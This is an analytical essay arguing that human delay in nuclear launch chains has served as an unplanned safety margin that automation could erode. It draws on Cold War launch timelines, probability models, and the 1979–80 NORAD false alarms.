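# Human Delay in Nuclear Launch Chains as an Unplanned Safety Margin

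## From missile warning to launch order: the people in between

A nuclear launch chain is the sequence of people and machines that runs from the sensors that monitor for a missile attack, through a national leader, to the crews who fire the weapons. The people in it pass on warnings or orders (a relay), compare them with other information before anyone acts (a verification step), and occasionally pause, doubt or refuse when no rule requires it (hesitation). All of this takes time, and more than once during the Cold War officers used that time to find out that an apparent attack was a false alarm. The United States is now replacing much of its chain and intends to speed up parts of it with artificial intelligence. This has led to the argument that human delay has been an unplanned safety margin, and that automation will remove it without anyone having decided to do so.

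The US launch chain is the best documented. The US military uses the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack and carry the president's orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and the president doesn't need anyone's agreement to do so.

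Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call the standard this apparatus has to meet the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and a weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, uses the technical terms positive control for the first half and negative control for the second. Delay helps mostly with "never", because any check that might stop a mistaken launch could also stall a real order, or hold it up until the missile silo has been destroyed.

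The other eight nuclear-armed states have their own launch chains. In Britain, for example, the prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling submarine captains what to do if all communications fail. Hays finds no public evidence that US submarines carry anything similar. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* notes that some of these chains, including North Korea's, are hard to assess from outside.

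### Sensors and command posts

Infrared satellites give the first sign of an attack by detecting the heat of a rocket motor while it burns, and they send the data to the ground at once. Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then detect the missiles themselves once they fly into range. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, puts this at 10 to 20 minutes after launch. The military wants both reports, a rule officials call dual phenomenology, because heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, and whatever causes an error in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. This is the most important verification step in the chain. Much of the time it takes is the missile's flight into radar range, which faster computers cannot shorten, though other kinds of sensor might allow earlier confirmation.

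The warnings go to a handful of command posts:

- NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado Springs, makes the attack assessment: whether the warning is real, how large the attack is and what it threatens.
- Strategic Command in Omaha, the successor to the Cold War's Strategic Air Command, runs the nuclear forces. It also assesses the warning, and its commander briefs the president on the possible responses.
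- The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon connects people to one another. It reaches the White House, and it turns the president's decision into a launch order.
- An alternate center stands in the hills near the Maryland–Pennsylvania border, and two kinds of aircraft back up the posts on the ground. The E-4B can carry the president and the secretary of defense. The E-6B relays orders to submarines and can itself launch land-based missiles.

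*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that in 1980 the satellites and coastal radars sent data directly to all four ground posts, and NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of that data. A duty officer in Omaha could therefore compare the direct data on a submarine missile attack with NORAD's analysis. The remaining radars sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts depended on NORAD for that information.

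### The three warning conferences

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated a series of false warnings of attack. Their report describes how the command posts assess a warning through three levels of calls with each other, with more senior people joining at each level.

The lowest level is the missile display conference, which links the duty officers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director checks with the sensor sites while the Pentagon opens the line, then tells everyone on the call whether the launch threatens North America. If the NORAD commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference follows. It brings in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and can trigger precautions to help forces survive, such as preparing aircraft to take off. The third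 level, the missile attack conference, includes the president.

Display conferences were routine. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 of them on events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. For the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. Over the eighteen months, possible threats averaged about two a week. Hart and Goldwater attribute the volume to the operators' choice to keep the satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch. At that sensitivity, the satellites also respond to natural events, in the atmosphere and on the ground, whose heat resembles a rocket's. Duty officers had to distinguish these events from launches.

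Only four cases in that period reached the second level, and by October 1980 none had ever reached the third. One of the four was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Two were the false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980, which came from NORAD's own equipment. In the fourth, in March 1980, Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and the predicted impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a memo published by the National Security Archive, the Pentagon opened a threat assessment conference at 21:32 and closed it five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Soviet Kamchatka. By then Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post was rolling.

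Little more than the passing of time seems to have settled the question. As the missiles flew on, the wide forecast of where they would land narrowed to a known point. This kind of time is called slack, meaning time in the launch chain when someone can still find an error and stop the action. The five minutes in March 1980 did no harm because nobody had yet asked the president for a decision.

The series of conferences does not always add that much delay. Retired officials told Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, that notification still works from the bottom up, with more senior people joining gradually. But in what looked like a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge would probably bring in the president immediately. A false warning that looked like such an attack would therefore reach the president fastest and leave lower-ranking people the least time to recognize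 the error.

### Thirty minutes, step by step

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public schedule of the chain, counted in minutes from a Russian launch of land-based missiles against the United States. Bruce Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer and then spent decades studying nuclear command.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Position relative to the decision |
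|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket plumes and alert NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon | Before |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America | Before |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach | Before |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends a response | Before |
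| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack | Before |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates and may consult others | Before |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity | Decision |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon formats the launch order and transmits it | After |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, and missile crews aim, unlock and send launch signals | After |
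| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Irreversible |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate | |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch | Irreversible |

The first US launch comes 21 minutes after detection. Sixteen of those minutes are pre-decision delay, the time before the leader decides, and five are post-decision delay, the time between the decision and a launch that nobody can take back. A machine that carried the order from the president to the silos with no human relay could save at most five minutes on this schedule. Most of the delay comes earlier, in working out whether the warning is true and getting people to the telephone, with five minutes spent on the telephone alone.

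Around minute 10, the president hears the options and a recommendation before the radars have confirmed anything. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch without waiting for them. On Blair's figures, a president who took the full seven minutes to decide would have the second sensor's report before giving an order. A slow decision therefore allows time for a check that an immediate one would miss, even if the president has no doubts about the warning.

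This schedule applies to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. Russian warheads begin to land at about minute 27, and US missiles need five minutes to leave their silos, so the crews have to act by minute 22 and the president by minute 17. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations, whereas other writers use it for a launch before any warheads land. The United States deliberately does not say whether it would launch on warning. Harvey, a former Pentagon official, writes that it maintains a credible option to launch its land-based missiles within minutes of warning, but also that its submarines let a president ride out an attack and still strike back. The minute-17 deadline therefore applies only if the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed.

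Blair's schedule is a reconstruction of one scenario. Submarines close to the US coast could halve the flight time, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles from such submarines would probably escape detection altogether. The published estimates agree that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. That agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because later accounts, including Knight-Boyle's, rely on Blair for many of their timings.

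### After the president decides

The president's choice goes through other people before it reaches a weapon. It is first received by what Harvey calls the "first tier", which, depending on circumstances, could be the secretary of defense, the head of Strategic Command, the colonel on duty in the Pentagon's command center or an officer aboard an E-6B. The recipient asks the president to read a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code only proves the speaker's identity. The command center then writes an emergency action message, the coded, preformatted message that carries a US nuclear order to the forces. It is about 150 characters long, according to Knight-Boyle, and contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that the center could send it within one minute of hearing the president,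 while Blair estimates two or three.

At this stage, Strategic Command mainly retransmits the message. Relays of this kind can introduce errors as well as catch them, so a human link is not always a safeguard. Blair knew personally of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

Crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. This tells them whether the order is authentic, but they cannot check whether the attack that prompted it is real. Land-based missiles come in squadrons of 50, with five crews of two officers each, and the crews "vote" by turning their keys together. Two votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still go if three crews, six officers in all, refused. The arrangement was plainly designed to ensure that a launch order is always carried out, and it leaves little room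 for one person's hesitation to change the outcome. On a submarine, a launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. Bombers take hours, and commanders can call them back. The delay after a launch decision therefore ranges from a couple of minutes for missiles in silos to most of a working day for bombers.

There is more room for questions when the president starts the conversation and no missiles are on their way. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would respond to such a call by first asking his own operations center what was going on, and that anyone who received an unexplained order should ask for more information. The posts and message format would be the same as in an attack, but there would be no thirty-minute countdown.

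### The argument in five premises

Some of the delay in the chain is deliberate. Hays writes that permissive action links, the electronic locks that keep a weapon from arming without the right code, were "deliberately designed to slow the process" and leave time for a last human check. He warns that automation at this stage could "erode necessary friction". The argument about an unplanned margin concerns the remaining delay, the minutes people spend dialling advisers, reading codes aloud, typing a message and waiting for someone senior to pick up.

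US policy keeps people in the launch chain but does not address how much time they should have. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated that commitment and added that his command would use artificial intelligence "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Both commitments could be kept even if the chain lost most of its spare time.

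The argument makes two separate claims, that the delay has protected people and that it will disappear without a decision, and either could be true without the other. Its premises are these:

1. Human steps in the launch chain take time.
2. People have found errors in that time, while they could still stop the action.
3. Nobody designed the time for that purpose.
4. Automation removes the time.
5. Nobody decides that the time should go.

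Therefore, as automation spreads through the launch chain, the chain becomes less safe and nobody notices.

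## When delay catches an error

A launch chain can be slow and still catch no errors, in which case it has delay but no slack. If six posts in a row each take a minute to forward the same mistaken warning, and nobody learns anything relevant to it in that time, the warning reaches the leader six minutes late and still wrong.

### Four conditions

Delay helps only if all of these are true:

1. New information arrives during it.
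2. Someone looks at that information.
3. That person can stop the process.
4. The next step has not yet become irreversible.

In a hypothetical case, a faulty circuit board puts twenty missiles on the screen at a command post. A radar station that should detect them shows nothing, and its operator phones at minute 5 to report this. The duty officer tells everyone on the line that the warning is false, and a launch planned for minute 8 does not happen.

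The delay would not catch the error if any one of four details were different. If real missiles on that path would not come within the radar's range until minute 12, the operator would have nothing to report before the launch, and the eight minutes would not help. If the operator phoned at minute 5 while the duty officer was busy reading the warning to the next post, the call might go unanswered. The duty officer might take the call and understand it, but be able only to pass messages on, while the people further along would stop only on the order of a commander she could not reach. Finally, faster equipment might bring the launch forward to minute 4, a minute before the call.

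"New" here means new to the person checking. If an officer notices after a few minutes that all twenty missiles have suspiciously identical tracks, the officer has learned something, even though no further sensor data has arrived.

Under these conditions, the minutes before a leader's decision are more useful for catching an error than the minutes after it. Before the decision, sensors are still sending data and experienced people are comparing what they see. Afterwards, the missile crews can check only the codes, so someone elsewhere would have to discover the error and get a second message to them before they turned their keys. Blair's schedule has five minutes between decision and launch, but perhaps only a little of that time could be used to catch an error.

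### How long an error survives

How much a minute of slack is worth depends on how fast people find errors. In the simplest model they find them at a constant rate, so that an error still hidden at minute 6 is as likely to come to light in the next minute as it was at the start. The chance that an error survives *t* minutes is then

e^(−t/m)

where *m* is the mean time people need to find one. If *m* is 4 minutes, an error has a 14% chance of surviving 8 minutes of slack and a 47% chance of surviving 3.

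In this model, losing five minutes always multiplies the surviving errors by about 3.5. In a chain with 21 minutes of slack, the share of errors that survive would rise from 0.5% to 1.8%. This absolute increase is much smaller than the one caused by cutting 8 minutes to 3, so losing five minutes is most dangerous where time is already short.

The constant rate is a convenient assumption, but it fits launch chains poorly because information often arrives at set times. If the only report that can expose an error comes at minute 6, cutting the slack from 8 minutes to 7 doesn't affect the chance of catching the error, but cutting it from 7 to 5 eliminates that chance. The radar confirmation in the US chain is much more like this example than like clues arriving at a constant rate.

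Errors also differ in difficulty. Suppose people need a mean of 1 minute to find half of them and 7 minutes to find the other half. The overall mean is still 4, but now 35% remain undetected after 3 minutes and 16% after 8. People find most of the easy errors early, so the later minutes go mainly to the hard ones. Some errors may be impossible to find from inside the chain, however long the delay. The detection rate can also change over time. It may rise when more experienced people join the call, or fall once everyone has settled on an interpretation.

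In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) use the same formula for false warnings. They list the constant rate among the assumptions that come from mathematical reasoning and still need to be checked against data.

### Checks in series

Some of the delay exists because people are checking warnings, and several checks in a row can catch far more false warnings than one. Suppose three people examine every warning in turn, and each mistakenly passes 10% of the false ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three pass only 0.1% of false warnings (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

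Now suppose that in 5% of cases a single fault fools all three (a common-cause error), perhaps because one computer feeds them the same bad data. Together the three now miss about 5% of false warnings, fifty times as many as before, nearly all because of the shared fault. A fourth checker who relied on the same computer would make almost no difference.

Extra checks also stop real warnings. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of real warnings, a chain of three people rejects 14% and a chain of four rejects 19%. When the checkers share a common-cause error, each added person can therefore block more real warnings while catching hardly any more false ones. One check that uses different evidence is more useful than several that reuse the same evidence, which is why it helps to have both heat and radar echoes.

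Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compare ways of deciding which projects to accept when everyone involved makes mistakes. In their hierarchy, a project needs approval from each level in turn. In their "polyarchy", one person's approval is enough. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but also reject more good ones.

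Sah and Stiglitz also work out when a group should require unanimity. Applied to warnings, their condition compares the share that are false, multiplied by the harm of acting on a false one, with the share that are real, multiplied by the harm of ignoring a real one. With the error rates above, requiring all three people to agree is better than requiring any two once the first product is about five times the second. In peacetime practically every warning is false, so the condition is easy to meet unless a leader thinks that failing to launch would be enormously worse than launching by mistake.

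The warning conferences worked as a hierarchy of this kind. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983. The command posts held 17,796 routine display conferences and another 999 on possible threats. Six cases went on to a threat assessment conference, and none to a missile attack conference. The lowest level rejected nearly all the cases, so the process took very little of senior people's time.

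Sah and Stiglitz's model leaves out two features of a launch chain. It assumes that each person's mistakes are independent of everyone else's, which excludes errors with a common cause. It also assumes that every level of the hierarchy evaluates the project, but a relay in a launch chain can forward a message without examining it, which adds delay without rejecting anything. Sah and Stiglitz do note that talking takes time. If each of four people needs a minute to share what they know, a joint call takes four minutes, and separate calls between every pair take twelve.

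### The time budget

A missile's flight time is fixed, and everything the defender does before launching has to fit inside it. The time relays take therefore leaves less time for the leader.

Marsh calculated this time budget for 1985. Satellites report a launch within about two minutes, a second kind of sensor confirms it 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, and NORAD's commander takes half a minute to state a level of confidence. Carrying out a launch order nominally takes three minutes, but Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, to allow for "shock, confusion, dismay, denial, and undue pressure". That leaves the president 14 to 21 minutes in an attack by land-based missiles. In an attack by submarine missiles with a 12-minute flight, it leaves three minutes at best, and none if the crews need six minutes to carry out the order. In Marsh's timeline, radar confirms the attack several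 minutes earlier than in Blair's, so the president has more time to use the confirmation.

Verifying a warning uses up some of the time available for a decision. Marsh, like Barrett and colleagues, distinguishes between launching when one kind of sensor reports an attack ("launch on warning") and launching only when two kinds agree ("launch under attack"). The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to Barrett and colleagues' article puts the most likely decision time for a US president facing land-based missiles at about 20 minutes with one kind of sensor and 15 with two. For submarine-launched missiles, the president has about three minutes with one kind and effectively none with two.

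Because the total time is fixed, automating the early steps does not necessarily leave people less time to find an error, which complicates the case against automation. Suppose the president must decide by minute 17. If officers take nine minutes to assess and relay the warning, the president has eight. If machines cut the nine minutes to four, the president has thirteen. People still have 17 minutes to find an error, provided the president waits until the deadline, but five of those minutes move from duty officers, who can phone the sensor sites, to a president who may have just woken up. The time for finding an error shrinks only if the president decides as soon as the question arrives. Faster launch procedures can even add time, because they let the president decide later. The saved minutes help catch errors only if someone uses them for checking.

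Waiting can also reveal a false alarm without any checking. Marsh called a slow conference a possible "blessing in disguise" because if the system predicts impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still talking after 15, there was probably no attack. This helps only if a leader is willing to let the predicted impact time pass. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, argues that decision time matters more than how quickly the weapons can fire. He worries about forces on high alert mainly when warning is short and leaders have a reason to launch before they know more.

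The short time available for a launch decision is now a problem for China as well as the United States and Russia. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the US Department of Defense assessed in December 2025 that China has radars and infrared satellites meant to let it strike back before the first warheads detonate.

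### Models of accidental war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of war from false warnings and short deadlines. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from alarm to launch using false-alarm rates from NORAD's data. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. If they adopted it, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. This is the chance of a dangerous alarm, after which a leader might still decline to launch. Marsh had objected to an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey on this point, because in their model retaliation followed automatically whenever people took too long to resolve an alarm.

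Marsh estimated that waiting for a second kind of sensor would greatly reduce the risk of accidental war. From the six threat assessment conferences, she estimated roughly one serious false alarm a year. A country that launched on one kind of sensor could face an accidental war after as little as a year, if the president chose to launch each time. For a country that waited for two kinds, she calculated an expected wait of 19,467 years before a second false alarm began within 27 minutes of the first, early enough for the two to overlap.

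That number holds only if the two alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that misled both kinds of sensor at once, or corrupted both reports before anyone read them, the expected wait would be about 100 years. Six cases are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a hundred from zero.

Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed of these models. They took the mean time to resolve an alarm to be between 1 and 6 minutes, most likely 3.5, and drew their decision times from Wallace and colleagues. Putting the most likely values for a one-sensor launch into the survival formula gives these results:

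| Apparent attack | Decision time (minutes) | Chance that a false warning is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, United States warned | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles, Russia warned | 16 | 1% |
| Submarine missiles, United States warned | 3.25 | 40% |
| Submarine missiles, Russia warned | About 0 | About 100% |

At the 1980 rate of 149 possible threats a year, the United States would have eight or nine alarms during a three-week crisis. If they all looked like land-based missiles, one alarm would remain unresolved past the deadline in about every forty crises, compared with three or four in each crisis if they all looked like submarine-launched missiles.

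In their preprint, Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of an accidental US or Russian launch at 2% on average, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. They then tested the effect of moving missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which changes almost nothing except decision time. The median fell to 0.5% if one country did it and to 0.3% if both did.

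The direction of that result is more believable than its size. Nobody has measured how often leaders launch on a false warning, so Barrett and colleagues had to assume a rate. For calm periods they had one case, Russia's alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, from which their method estimated an average launch probability of one in three. For crises they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. By their calculation, 37 years without such a war rules out only an average annual probability of war above about 8%. Better data may not exist. Podvig (2025), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, writes that there are virtually no documents on accidents and that most of what people know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are public.

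According to the models, a crisis may also remove a check. Barrett and colleagues cite Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them could justify high confidence in an attack. In a tense period, intelligence might already point towards war, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor would be enough to justify that confidence.

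### Slack and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general theory of why this happens in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are also tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow one another so quickly and rigidly that there is little time or room to intervene. People can often find unplanned buffers and substitutes in loosely coupled systems, but designers have to build them into tightly coupled ones beforehand. The claim about nuclear delay is close to a special case of this theory, because automation would tighten the coupling and remove the unplanned buffers.

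The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found more close calls than the official safety record suggested, and cases where backup systems had created new dangers.

Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* explains why these forces became so tightly coupled. A conventional army can lose one unit and save the rest, but a single submarine could destroy much of a bomber force or kill the national leadership. Commanders therefore react centrally and at once to small threats. Bracken thinks this complexity has made a single failure less likely to start a war, because each layer adds its own checks. He worries about several errors occurring together during an alert, when commanders have deliberately relaxed some of those checks.

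His example is one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis. The US military command in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. These errors had no common cause, but they arrived within the same few hours and seemed to confirm one another. New information can therefore make a false picture more convincing instead of correcting it.

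A rival group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organizations run dangerous, tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and attributed their safety records to constant training, overlapping duties and leaders who put safety first. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing.

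This is a serious reply because only the ratio of *t* to *m* matters in the survival formula. A team that takes a mean of 1.5 minutes to find an error gets as much protection from 3 minutes as a team with a mean of 4 minutes gets from 8. Good training or a good machine could therefore make up for lost time, but only for errors that someone could find in the time left. A carrier crew also learns from its mistakes because it lands aircraft every day, whereas nobody has ever practised on a real nuclear attack.

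The safety record does not settle the dispute, because the same incident can be read as evidence that the safeguards worked or that everyone was lucky. Sagan, quoted by Ford, calls this "the catch 22 of close calls." Asking which of the four conditions held, and whether anyone had arranged for them to hold, at least makes the question of safeguards or luck more specific.

### Decisions against the clock

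Experiments can partly answer whether leaders would use extra minutes well. In simple laboratory tasks, people usually make fewer mistakes when they work more slowly, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. But unlike a leader facing a possible nuclear attack, a participant judging shapes on a screen has all the evidence from the start and isn't afraid of dying.

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at IFSH in Hamburg, used a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, which puts the participant in the president's place as missiles appear to approach. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the participant has 15 minutes to respond and chooses among strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that Weiner and Kütt collected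 their data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021.

Kütt told the Guardian that most participants chose to escalate and very few decided not to respond, according to VRScout's *VR Game Lets You Launch (Or Not Launch) A Nuclear Strike*. Weiner added that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thought some picked an option just to get it over with. In their summary for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the two researchers conclude that the results cast doubt on the expectation that a president would decide rationally under attack.

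If Weiner is right about those participants, they stopped deliberating because the situation was unbearable, and a longer deadline might not have kept them deliberating. The scenario, as its designers describe it, has a single 15-minute limit, so it shows how people behave under that limit but not how more time would affect them. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, with release set for December 2025. The transcripts could show how participants used their time, such as whether they asked about the warning itself or only about the strikes.

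Whether delay catches an error also depends on the options presented. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes experiments in which many people chose not to launch when that was an explicit option, but most chose some form of retaliation when it was not. A president who has ten extra minutes but only a list of strikes might spend the whole time comparing them.

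## Verification: the false warnings of 1979 and 1980

In November 1979, and twice in June 1980, faults in NORAD's equipment sent US command posts false reports of Soviet missiles. These warnings are unusually well documented because the Pentagon had to explain them to President Jimmy Carter and the Senate, and much of the correspondence is now public. The documents often give times to the minute, which makes it possible to separate the time officers spent checking the warnings from the time they spent completing procedures.

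An officer who saw missiles on the screen could check whether the satellites and radars had detected anything, whether the other command posts had the same numbers, as they should have, and whether the attack followed a recognizable plan, as a real one would be expected to. Only the first check used evidence from outside the equipment that had produced the warning.

### What the duty officers had practised

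Of the 147 display conferences on possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980, only four led to a threat assessment conference, and none to a missile attack conference. Routine conferences occurred about twelve times a day in the first half of 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, every one of those had a physical cause, either a signal that a sensor had actually detected or a change in the sensors themselves.

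NORAD's spokesmen guessed that a computer or communications equipment sent out false information only two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such cases before June 1980. The officers therefore had daily practice in telling missiles from other sources of heat, but almost none in dealing with false warnings produced by the equipment itself.

Even a working sensor could give a false warning. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars, tracking a spent rocket body, indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon brought William Odom, a military aide in the White House, into a threat assessment conference by telephone. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system"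 and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. By his reading of the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have called in the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted moment of impact passed.

### 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, a simulated Soviet attack entered the live warning system at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that NORAD was testing its computers with attack-simulation software, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the regular warning display. Newspapers had incorrectly reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape. In a March 1980 letter published by the Archive, NORAD's commander wrote that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce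 the exact fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The screens showed some 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that the display looked as an all-out attack should, with missiles heading for command centers, bombers and missile silos. NORAD's computer automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

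Only one of the three comparisons, the one with the sensors, could therefore expose the error. The other two were useless or even misleading. The pattern looked plausible because somebody had written it to be plausible, and the posts agreed with one another because the same computer was feeding them all, a textbook common-cause error.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter how officers recognized the 1979 warning as false, in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's display with their direct sensor data, and they noticed discrepancies within sixty seconds. NORAD's own staff began to notice them after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. The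 officers also needed to know that the sensors were working, because a broken radar would show no missiles either.

Published accounts disagree about how long the doubt lasted. Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference had conclusively judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) also gives six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight, counted from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no strategic attack was under way. The two figures probably measure different things. If so, officers saw the first discrepancies after one minute, the false data stopped after three by the Foundation's account, the conference reached its conclusion in less than six, and NORAD made its formal assessment at eight. NORAD officers later told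 Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Brown conceded that mistakes had occurred and said the Pentagon was reviewing the rules for launching both kinds of aircraft.

It is less clear whether any nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews receiving the warning and strapping themselves into their chairs. They could have done that without an order to raise the alert, so this account is compatible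 with Brown's memo, but the claim about the bombers contradicts it. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands involved, but he also had good reason to reassure the president.

Test data got into the live system twice more the following March. On 5 March, the computer at a new West Coast radar site, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. The next day, during a test of the satellite warning system, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position and sent test data out as real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), everyone taking part in the second test had received 72 hours' notice. Lights at NORAD marked the data as a test, and a voice line to all the posts was already open. Everyone concerned recognized the mistake immediately, and no forces moved on either day.

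The mistake of 6 March was much like the one in November, but the officers were ready for it, and the preparations had cut the time they needed to catch it.

### 3 June 1980

The next fault was in the communications equipment. NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the device that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

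On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the screen at the alternate command center briefly showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared before anyone acted on them, and NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later, false missile counts appeared again and lasted longer.

The timeline below combines NORAD's chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Hart and Goldwater's account. The sources sometimes differ by about a minute, and the engine shutdown time is approximate.

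| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, a much larger number, soon 200. SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch. |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports all clear: no sensor has detected anything. |
| About 02:29 | SAC's screen has cleared. The crews shut down their engines but stay on board. |
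| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles. |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference. |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a threat assessment conference. |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 02:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no". |
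| 02:57 | The conference ends. SAC ends its own alert a minute later. |

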